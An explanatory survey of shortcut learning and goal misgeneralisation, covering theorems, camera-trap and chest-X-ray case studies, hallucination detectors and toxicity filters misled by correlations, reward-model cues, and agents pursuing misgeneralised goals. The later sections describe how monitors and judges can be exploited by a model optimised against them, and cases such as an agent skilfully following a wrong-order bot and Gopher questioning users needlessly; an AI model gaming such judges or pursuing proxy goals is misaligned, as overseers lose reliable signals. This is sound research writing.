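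### Cues in easy tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that existing explanations failed for tasks that ought to be easy. They designed tasks in which the intended feature always predicts the label and separates the classes linearly, so neither noise nor complexity gives a reason to use the cue. The cue is sometimes wrong, takes only two values, and is independent of the intended feature within each class. One task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a "background colour" added as a separate input. The more strongly the colour correlated with the label in training, the worse a linear classifier did on test pictures where the correlation was reversed.

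They trace the failure to two skews that the correlation produces in the data. The statistical skew is the imbalance in the table above, and it affects the model because gradient descent is slow. In the linear model with 5% exceptions, the background's weight first climbs to about ln 19, or 2.9, if the model has not yet learned the shape. As the shape's weight grows, the background's weight falls to half that value and no further. The shape's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the background's share of the decision shrinks extremely slowly.

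The geometric skew remains even after unlimited training. Gradient descent on this loss moves towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. When the examples are varied, classifying a few exceptions by their own features takes smaller weights than classifying every example that way, so the smallest-weight classifier uses the background for the majority and the remaining features for the exceptions. This may partly explain why the Waterbirds networks in the previous section fitted every training example but still did badly on new waterbirds on land. Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers in such easy tasks rely on the cue only because of the two skews.

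### How fast the network learns each feature

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, work out the start of the race between cue and intended feature exactly. Let α be the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and let β<sup>c</sup> and β<sup>s</sup> be the strengths of the intended feature and the cue. At the start, every example pushes towards the intended feature, so the network learns it at the rate β<sup>c</sup>/2. For the cue, the exceptions cancel an equal number of usual examples. That leaves a net share of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and the network learns the cue at the rate β<sup>s</sup>(2α − 1)/2. The cue is ahead if

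$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

A cue that agrees with the label in 95% of examples needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature for training to settle on it, but a cue that agrees in 60% needs to be five times as strong.

When the condition holds, the loss on the exceptions at first rises above its starting value, even though the average loss is falling. At that stage the network learns the intended feature no more slowly than it would without the cue. The interference appears in the next term of the calculation, the rate at which learning slows, which for the intended feature increases with the strength of the cue, so starvation begins almost immediately.

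The result rests on strong assumptions. Fazla and Hashemi use the same wide-network approximation as Pezeshki and colleagues, assume that separate parts of the network process the cue and the intended feature, and in the basic version give every example the same strengths. They also leave "strength" undefined, so nobody can check the condition in advance for a real data set. The theorem guarantees only that the ordering lasts for a period of unspecified length after training starts, which does not establish their claim that the cue's effect will be evident throughout training. They did find some supporting evidence in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. During training, they regularly showed it the birds and the backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, its response to the backgrounds settled much earlier than its response to the birds.

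### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse the whole of training without requiring the network to be almost linear. Their inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples, and the other numbers are noise. A network can read the cue from one number, but it has to combine two to find the intended feature.

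The network has one layer of hidden units between input and output. LaBonte and Muthukumar train all its weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a batch of examples, and every batch is new. The network therefore cannot memorise its data. Training goes through these stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as the unit's effect on the output, so the unit starts to help.
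2. The cue's weights then grow by a fixed proportion at every step. The XOR weights can grow proportionally too, but they get a much smaller head start, by a factor of √*d* (ten, for inputs of 100 numbers). By the end of this stage the network's answer is the cue's answer on nearly all inputs.
3. For most of the training time, the network is confidently right on the usual examples and equally confidently wrong on the exceptions. The cue's growth slows but does not stop. The push towards XOR shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, so the XOR weights stay close to where they started.

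As *d* grows, accuracy on the usual examples approaches 100% and accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero. This happens within a number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR without the cue. The theorem covers both the network learning the cue first and the starvation that follows, in a network that can form new features.

This result relies on the extreme assumption that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer, falling to zero in the limit. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this only for the last stage, where it keeps the cue growing. If the share is constant, the cue's growth reaches a balance like the one in the table above, and the push towards XOR stops shrinking. In their simulations with larger shares, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly.

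They have no full proof for this case, but they calculate how long the intended feature takes to catch up in an idealised network with a single hidden unit. If *w*₀ is the starting size of its XOR weight, the time is

$$\tau^{*} = \frac{\ln\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^{*}}/w_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^{*}}, \qquad \gamma^{*} = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the remaining push from the photographs. For *w*₀ = 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of time when one example in ten is an exception, 59 when one in a hundred is, and 404 when one in a thousand is. A developer who stops training at 100 units would conclude from the first two cases that networks eventually learn the intended feature, and from the third that they do not.

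The theorems differ in the learners they describe and in how much of the story they cover.

| Theorem | Learner | What it explains | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Linear classifier | Use of a cue in easy tasks | Two-valued cue, independent of the intended feature within a class |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide network | Starvation | Two weakly coupled features |
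| Hermann and colleagues | Very wide two-layer network | Effect of availability with nonlinear units, none with linear ones | Small spread in the data, approximate formula for the network |
| Fazla and Hashemi | Very wide network | The cue's early lead | Only the start of training, separate parts for each feature |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer network, ordinary training | The cue's early lead and starvation | Exceptions become vanishingly rare |

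Hermann and colleagues call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but a proof for two-layer networks can't establish that. All five theorems concern classifiers. They should carry over to imitation learning, which is the same mathematical problem, but they don't cover reinforcement learning, where the policy influences which examples it sees. An agent that already earns its reward by following a cue might never visit the situations that would teach it not to rely on that cue, which would make starvation worse.

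### Where in the network the shortcut sits

The theories above mostly do not indicate which layers of a deep network go wrong. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this on four image networks. They used three sets of pictures: Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects to which they added a digit indicating the class. For each set they made a clean version, in which the cue was uninformative, and a skewed version, in which they made the cue match the label in all but a few pictures. In the more extreme skew, they did this for 127 of every 128 pictures. Training on that version raised ResNet-18's error on clean Waterbirds pictures from 2.1% to 18.2%. For VGG-11, an older network, a strongly visible digit raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 7.2% to 52.4%.

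To find out which layers were responsible, they divided each network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks in parallel. The two networks in a pair shared some blocks, while the remaining blocks of one learned from clean pictures and those of the other from skewed ones. This gives two measurements:

- **Encoding of the cue.** Train the later blocks on skewed pictures twice, once on top of early blocks from the skewed network and once on top of early blocks from the clean one. Any extra error in the first case comes from early blocks that make the cue easy to use.
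- **Forgetting of the intended feature.** Keep the early blocks of the skewed network and train the later ones on clean pictures. Any error above that of a fully clean network comes from early blocks that have lost information about the intended feature.

The networks encoded the cue in earlier blocks and lost the intended feature in later ones, so no single block accounted for the damage. With the extreme skew, the last layer accounted for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting in every combination of network and data set, but for very little of the encoding in most of them.

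Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this as shallow layers encoding the cue and deep layers forgetting the intended feature. The claim about deep layers holds up well, but the depth at which the cue is encoded depends on the cue. In DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the digit's encoding on CIFAR-10. For gender in the celebrity photographs, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for about 60% in all four networks. That seems reasonable, since recognising gender in a face takes more processing than spotting a digit in a corner. The first block, a simple detector of edges and colours, contributed little anywhere.

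### Does the network also learn the intended feature?

Theories differ on whether the network learns the intended feature alongside the correlated cue. In the XOR theorem, the intended feature stays near its starting size, so a later repair has almost nothing to recover. In the simulations with more exceptions to the correlation, the same kind of network learns both features, in separate groups of hidden units. Fazla and Hashemi assume this separation.

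If the last layer accounts for 67% to 88% of forgetting, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's figures indicate, then retraining only that layer on clean pictures removes that share of the added error. Most of the information about birds and faces was still in the earlier layers, but the last layer had given it too little weight. Removing the other 12% to 33% required changes to the earlier layers. However, Tsoy and Konstantinov had first trained these networks on ImageNet, so the networks probably had useful bird detectors before training on skewed pictures. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network starts from random weights and has to learn XOR while the cue is already reducing the loss. The two results are compatible if pretraining makes the intended feature more available, though neither study tests that.

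Results also differ on whether the network keeps the cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, it does so even after learning XOR. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that, in networks trained on coloured digits with large steps, reliance on the colour built up within a hidden unit and then a single large update reset it. The paper tentatively attributes these updates to exceptions that the network had got wrong.

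The optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The task had a complicated intended feature that always predicted the label and a simple cue that was less reliable. The network trained with SGD relied heavily on the cue, while the one trained with Adam learned more of the intended feature and scored better on the test. Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' example with points on a plane, where no point contradicted the horizontal coordinate. A plausible explanation is that an optimiser can help a network learn from exceptions to a cue, but only if the training data contains some.

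A developer can test whether a particular network has learned the intended feature by retraining its last layer on examples where the cue is uninformative and measuring how much accuracy recovers. This requires knowing the cue and having such examples.

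## Classifiers that learned the wrong feature

Developers usually don't know which cue a classifier relies on, since test examples from the same source as the training data don't reveal it. Researchers have found such cues by testing classifiers on data from other sources and, more recently, by editing inputs to remove a suspected cue.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one spot, so its pictures share nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used such pictures to measure how well a classifier recognises familiar species in unfamiliar places. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and sorted the animals into 15 classes. Because all the sites were in one region, the species stayed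 much the same and mainly the surroundings changed. They trained a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, on even-day pictures from ten of the cameras. They then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

The network named the wrong animal in 19% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% of those from new ones. The background is a likely cause, because each site had its own mix of species and a network that recognises the site can use it to predict the animal. When every picture was cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping narrowed the gap from 22 to 12 percentage points, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and the study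 did not separate their effects from the background's.

Training on more pictures from the same sites hardly improved accuracy at new sites. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available pictures per site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needs about 10,000 training pictures to reach the error rate at new sites that 500 pictures give at familiar ones.

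Finding an animal in a picture transferred to new sites much better than identifying its species. A detector that could use the whole burst of frames from one trigger scored about 85% on a standard measure of precision at both familiar and new sites. Beery, Morris and Yang built on this difference in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019). They proposed a general detector to find the animals and a species classifier for each new region, trained on a small set of labelled pictures. They also reported that accuracy in a new region can collapse because the backgrounds are different or because the classifier has never seen some of the species.

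The problem persists. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model for the same kind of shift and evaluates it on pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest. Shifts also happen over time at the same place. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because vegetation and species change with the seasons, which made the task harder when they used a single cut-off date. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) studies recognition over time.

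### X-rays that revealed the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) could identify and measure the spurious cue, which was the hospital system each X-ray came from. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

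The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore scores 0.861 on their combined test images.

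A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that combined test, but this score was misleading because most of the apparent gain over networks trained on one hospital came from telling the hospitals apart. The extra data did not make it better at telling patients apart within a hospital. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, while the networks trained on each hospital alone had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own hospital's images. In Indiana, which supplied no training images, it scored 0.815, no worse than the single-hospital networks (0.756 and 0.725), although these estimates are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images.

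Zech and colleagues then tested whether the link between hospital and disease was responsible. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
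| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the link grew stronger, the network did better on new images from the same hospitals, and the gap between those results and its results on Indiana images widened. When the rates were equal, there was practically no gap. This is stronger evidence than a drop at a new site, because the experimenters controlled the correlation directly.

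A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden where the image came from.

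Part of the link came from the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images. It counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two hospitals' images. Most of the Mount Sinai images also came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too sick to go to the radiology department.

Training and testing in a single hospital would not have avoided the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient images from emergency images with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers could explain the network's accuracy only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

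Testing at many hospitals does not expose every spurious cue either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube as well. A classifier that detects tubes might score well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones it could help.

Later work has found that performance can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays collected up to February 2021. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on test images from that collection and 0.67 on a later collection from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. The two collections must have differed in some way, but the scores alone are not enough to identify a cue that the network relied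 on.

### Confident errors about people who don't exist

A spurious correlation can also affect the tools that developers use to catch a model's mistakes. Language models sometimes produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations. Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it makes something up than when it recalls a fact. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested that assumption using a correlation whose strength they controlled.

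Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. With a probability ρ that the researchers set, an attribute was the one assigned to the person's surname, and otherwise it was random. They trained small language models with the GPT-2 design on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of these people and of altered copies with a different middle name, who were not in the training data. A detector had to identify the made-up answers from the model's behaviour.

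Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces, and ρ measures how strongly a person's surname predicts theirs. If ρ is 0, a well-trained model gives nearly all its probability to the right city for people in its training data and about 1% to each city for anyone else, so a detector can easily tell the two groups apart. If ρ is 0.9, the surname alone justifies about 90% confidence in one city, and the model can be almost as confident about people outside its training data as about those in it.

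Wang and colleagues tried measures of how widely the model spreads its probability, a score based on its attention patterns, and a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught SmolLM2 about the invented people, although this 1.7-billion-parameter model had already been trained on ordinary text.

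The researchers also trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people, but this did not solve the problem. When the correlation was stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions about known people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with a hundred million.

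The experiment counts any answer about an invented person as an error. For a real stranger with the same surname, a guess with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time as long as the link held, so the model's confidence is not unreasonable as a forecast. But the detectors depend on a difference between guessing and recalling, and the correlation makes that difference small. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide networks. In their simplified setting, a learner that generalises picks up the correlation and is confident about cases it has never seen, while one that only memorises is easy to check but can't make useful predictions about new cases.

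They also looked for the effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They could not set ρ for these models, so they instead measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Models answered more confidently and consistently when this overlap was high. In the two models where they could run every detector, most detectors were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the greatest overlap. One question asked which academic society had elected a particular computer scientist in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which overlaps with "computer scientist" about eight times as much as the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

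This second part is weaker evidence than the first because overlap is only a proxy for a spurious correlation, and high-overlap questions may differ in other ways that make errors hard to detect.

### Candidate cues as yes/no rules

In the X-ray study people had to think of the hospital as a possible cue, and in the study of invented people the researchers planted the cue themselves. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues in text classifiers. Their main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by current standards. The method works as follows:

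1. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might go along with a label. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as "the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*".
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program removes duplicates. For the sentence pairs, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
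3. A statistical test keeps the rules that go along with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The program ranks these and keeps ten.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the rule no longer applies but the right label stays the same. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
5. The classifier labels the original and the rewritten example. If the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier depends on the cue.

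Step 5 showed that BERT depended on nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa on six, with the same result in three training runs of each model. Five of the rules are below. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule applies divided by the odds when it does not.

| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in the label's probability (points) | Dependent classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
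| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | Not established for either |

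Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a classifier may not use a correlation even when it is strong in the data. The row is poor evidence for this because the test had only 27 pairs of examples and, by their own calculation, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. The fall was also nearly as large as the one for negation words, which they tested with 421 pairs. RoBERTa's result on the fourth rule supports the claim much better, because its answers barely changed in a test with 78 pairs.

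Their experiment on film reviews also supports this. For each of two collections, the program found ten rules that correlated strongly with the labels, such as the presence of "excellent" or "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 rules matched enough reviews to be tested, and BERT depended on none of them. Its probabilities moved by less than one point on average. Presumably it recognised a favourable review whichever favourable words the editor had put in.

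The third task was to spot toxic comments on news sites, with about 269,000 comments for training. Six of the ten rules contained words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and others covered insults such as "idiot" and frequent use of "you". Removing the cues lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, most for insults. But the editor usually removed all the cues in a comment together, so each figure is an upper limit on that cue's own effect. In a stricter test that removed only one cue at a time, BERT still depended on nine of the ten.

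On a sentence-pair test set in which shared words are misleading, RoBERTa scored about 74% and BERT about 52%. On toxic comments, BERT's average accuracy was 93% but its worst-group accuracy was 59%, and RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower still, at 56%. Better pretraining apparently reduced reliance on shared words but not on the misleading cue in the toxic comments.

### Change the cue and keep everything else fixed

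The last steps of *UNMASK* are a general test for reliance on a cue, of the same kind as swapping Mexican food for Indian food in a review. Take *m* inputs that contain the cue, make a copy of each without it, and average the change in the probability of the label *y* that goes along with the cue:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\Big]$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is an original input and *x*<sub>j</sub>′ is its edited copy. If the edit changes only the cue, the right answer is the same for both, so any consistent change in the output comes from the cue.

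The result depends on the quality of the edits. A person who checked 100 edited texts judged that 94 had kept their label and 98 no longer contained the cue. But removing a word also alters the rhythm, length or tone of a sentence, and the classifier may respond to that. Removing several cues together makes each look more important than it is. Removing one cue can make it look less important than it is if the input carries the same information elsewhere. For example, painting over the metal token in an X-ray might barely change the output of a network that can recognise the hospital from most other parts of the image.

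Researchers can also change the intended feature and keep the cue. Wang and colleagues did this by altering a person's middle name and leaving the surname alone. The new name belonged to an unfamiliar person, so the correct answer became "I don't know", but when the correlation was strong the models often gave the city usually paired with the surname. A third option is to change the correlation in the training data and train again, as Zech and colleagues did with their five sets of patients. This avoids editing images but requires a full training run for each setting, and it shows what a training process tends to produce rather than what one finished classifier does.

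All of these tests can find only cues that a person or program has proposed. For toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared GPT-4o's proposals with the ten single words most strongly linked to a label. All ten were insults, so a developer who tested only those words would have missed the classifier's use of words for religious or racial groups. The full method found six of the eight groups that the data set's makers had marked, but missed "male" and "female". The method can't express cues such as topic or writing style, which no simple yes/no rule captures, so a cue may exist even when the method finds nothing.

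Unlike the editing test, testing on data from elsewhere can reveal that a classifier fails before anyone has guessed why, as it did with the camera traps, but it does not identify the cue. It also misses cues that predict the label in every dataset the developer thinks to test, such as the chest tubes. A developer who can run both tests would do well to use failures on outside data to find candidate cues for the editing test.

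### Classifiers that other systems learn from

A wrong label on a photograph may harm only the person who relies on it, but a classifier's mistakes have larger consequences when developers use it to train another system, which then learns from them. Developers use classifiers as filters that select training text, monitors that flag behaviour for correction, and judges that score a model's answers.

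If developers use a toxicity classifier like RoBERTa's to clean the text for a new language model, it will tend to remove harmless comments that mention minority groups, so the new model will be trained on less ordinary writing by and about them. The classifier may also let through abuse that avoids the usual insults. If developers instead penalise a model whenever a hallucination detector flags its output, the penalty will fall on hesitant errors but often miss errors that follow a strong association. Training could then make the model's remaining errors more confident, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

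The same problem can arise in learned reward models, which judge answers and are covered in a later section. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps of their method on RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. In the safety questions, a rule that looks for apologetic refusals predicted the preference correctly every time it applied. In other parts of the collection, length, formatting and a teacherly opening phrase also correlated with the preference. They did not test whether any model relies on these cues, so the result shows only that a reward model could learn them.

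A system trained on a classifier's scores also tests the classifier harder than ordinary inputs do. The animals in front of a camera trap do not change their surroundings in response to the network that labels them. A language model rewarded by a judge tries many answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that contain the judge's cue without the quality the cue used to indicate. The judge gets these distinguishing cases wrong. Learning to produce the cue is not goal misgeneralisation by the language model, because the training signal itself is wrong.

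## When a wrong feature amounts to a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skill after conditions change but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, unlike capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy loses the skill and does nothing useful.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order often went along, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped the bot for one that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, although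 it could observe its own rewards. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by doing nothing, so the skill it retained made its result worse.

### A definition from behaviour alone

Shah and colleagues say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, makes it do the task well there. They say that its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing some task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if three things hold in the new setting:

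- The model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

This use of "goal" does not require the network to represent the goal, let alone desire it. Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional, and "a little tuning" is hard to define precisely.

One of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt that told it to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 and to give the value once all the variables were known. The prompt included ten sample dialogues, each with an expression containing exactly two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for the value of each letter before answering. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked needless questions when there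 were none. When a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the answer, 8. Gopher could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour was consistent with the goal of questioning the user at least once before answering, which fits all ten dialogues as well as the intended goal does.

A model's behaviour can also fall between two goals. In a grid game by the same researchers, an agent earned reward for apples and lost it when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In a test of 200 steps, the monsters were often gone after the first 25, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It took more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, though fewer than one that always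 preferred them. Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, similarly found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the goal an agent pursued was often inexplicable.

### The agent-or-device test

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition with more mathematics in it. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did. On one explanation the policy is an agent that pursues some reward *R*. On the other it is a device, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action and pursues nothing. Nobody knows in advance which reward or which device to consider, so each explanation averages over many candidates:

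$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior weight that each candidate gets before anyone has seen the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new conditions, it earns little reward and its trajectories are on average more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

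Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, where a walker can move up, down, left or right. Their candidate agents each head for one particular square, with some chance of a random step. Their candidate devices respond only to the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal), so they cannot head for a distant square. In the results below, a smaller number in the two middle columns means a better explanation.

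| Behaviour | −log probability, agent | −log probability, device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, walker reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, walker wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, walker reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the walker that goes to the old place, the agent explanation makes the path about *e*<sup>15.9</sup>, or eight million, times as probable as the device explanation does. For the wandering walker, the two explanations fit almost equally well. A walk of 50 random steps in four directions has a −log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the device explanation did no better than chance and the agent explanation did slightly worse. The test also gives 0.9999 to the walker that succeeds. It separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, and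 the low reward marks the second row as a failure.

These numbers come from scripted trajectories of all four kinds, and the misgeneralising walker took the shortest path to the old goal. The table therefore shows that the test sorts ideal examples correctly, but not how clear the result would be for a trained network. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that a system made of several agents does not fit naturally into the scheme. For their trained game and maze agents, they instead identified a plausible proxy goal from behaviour.

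The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a delivery robot that cannot climb stairs has learned, in streets of bungalows, to take each parcel to the front door. In a block of flats, it takes parcels meant for the third floor to the street door. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation, because the robot heads purposefully for the wrong place and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues' definition does not, because a small amount of tuning would not get the parcels upstairs.

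*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal condition under which the failure is possible. Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. If a training procedure could return any robustly capable agent that does well in training, it could return one that goes wrong in that other situation. The proof does not give the probability of this, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

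### Can a classifier have a goal?

Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to classifiers. One of their cases is a network trained to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They describe the intended goal as detecting wolves, the misgeneralised goal as detecting snow, and the retained capability as detecting features of images. Similarly, they describe Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network as having learned to detect the hospital.

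Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because they think failures of aim and failures of skill are hard to separate in supervised learning (training on labelled examples). They point to the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. In reinforcement learning, skill roughly corresponds to learning how the environment responds to actions, and aim to learning what the reward is. An agent that takes a different route through every maze but always ends in the same corner shows both that it can navigate and where it is going. The wolf classifier gives only one answer per picture, and a wrong answer is equally consistent with being unable to recognise wolves and with looking for snow.

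Others treat the difference as one of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure is the improvement in prediction that comes from supposing that the system pursues a given goal with some level of competence, compared with supposing that it acts at random. Imagine a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves from the cheese hypothesis has an average log probability of

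$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

For a coin toss, the value is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. The maximum rises with each further decision. Fifty moves in four directions allow a score of up to 69.3, so a maze can provide far more evidence of a goal than a single label can.

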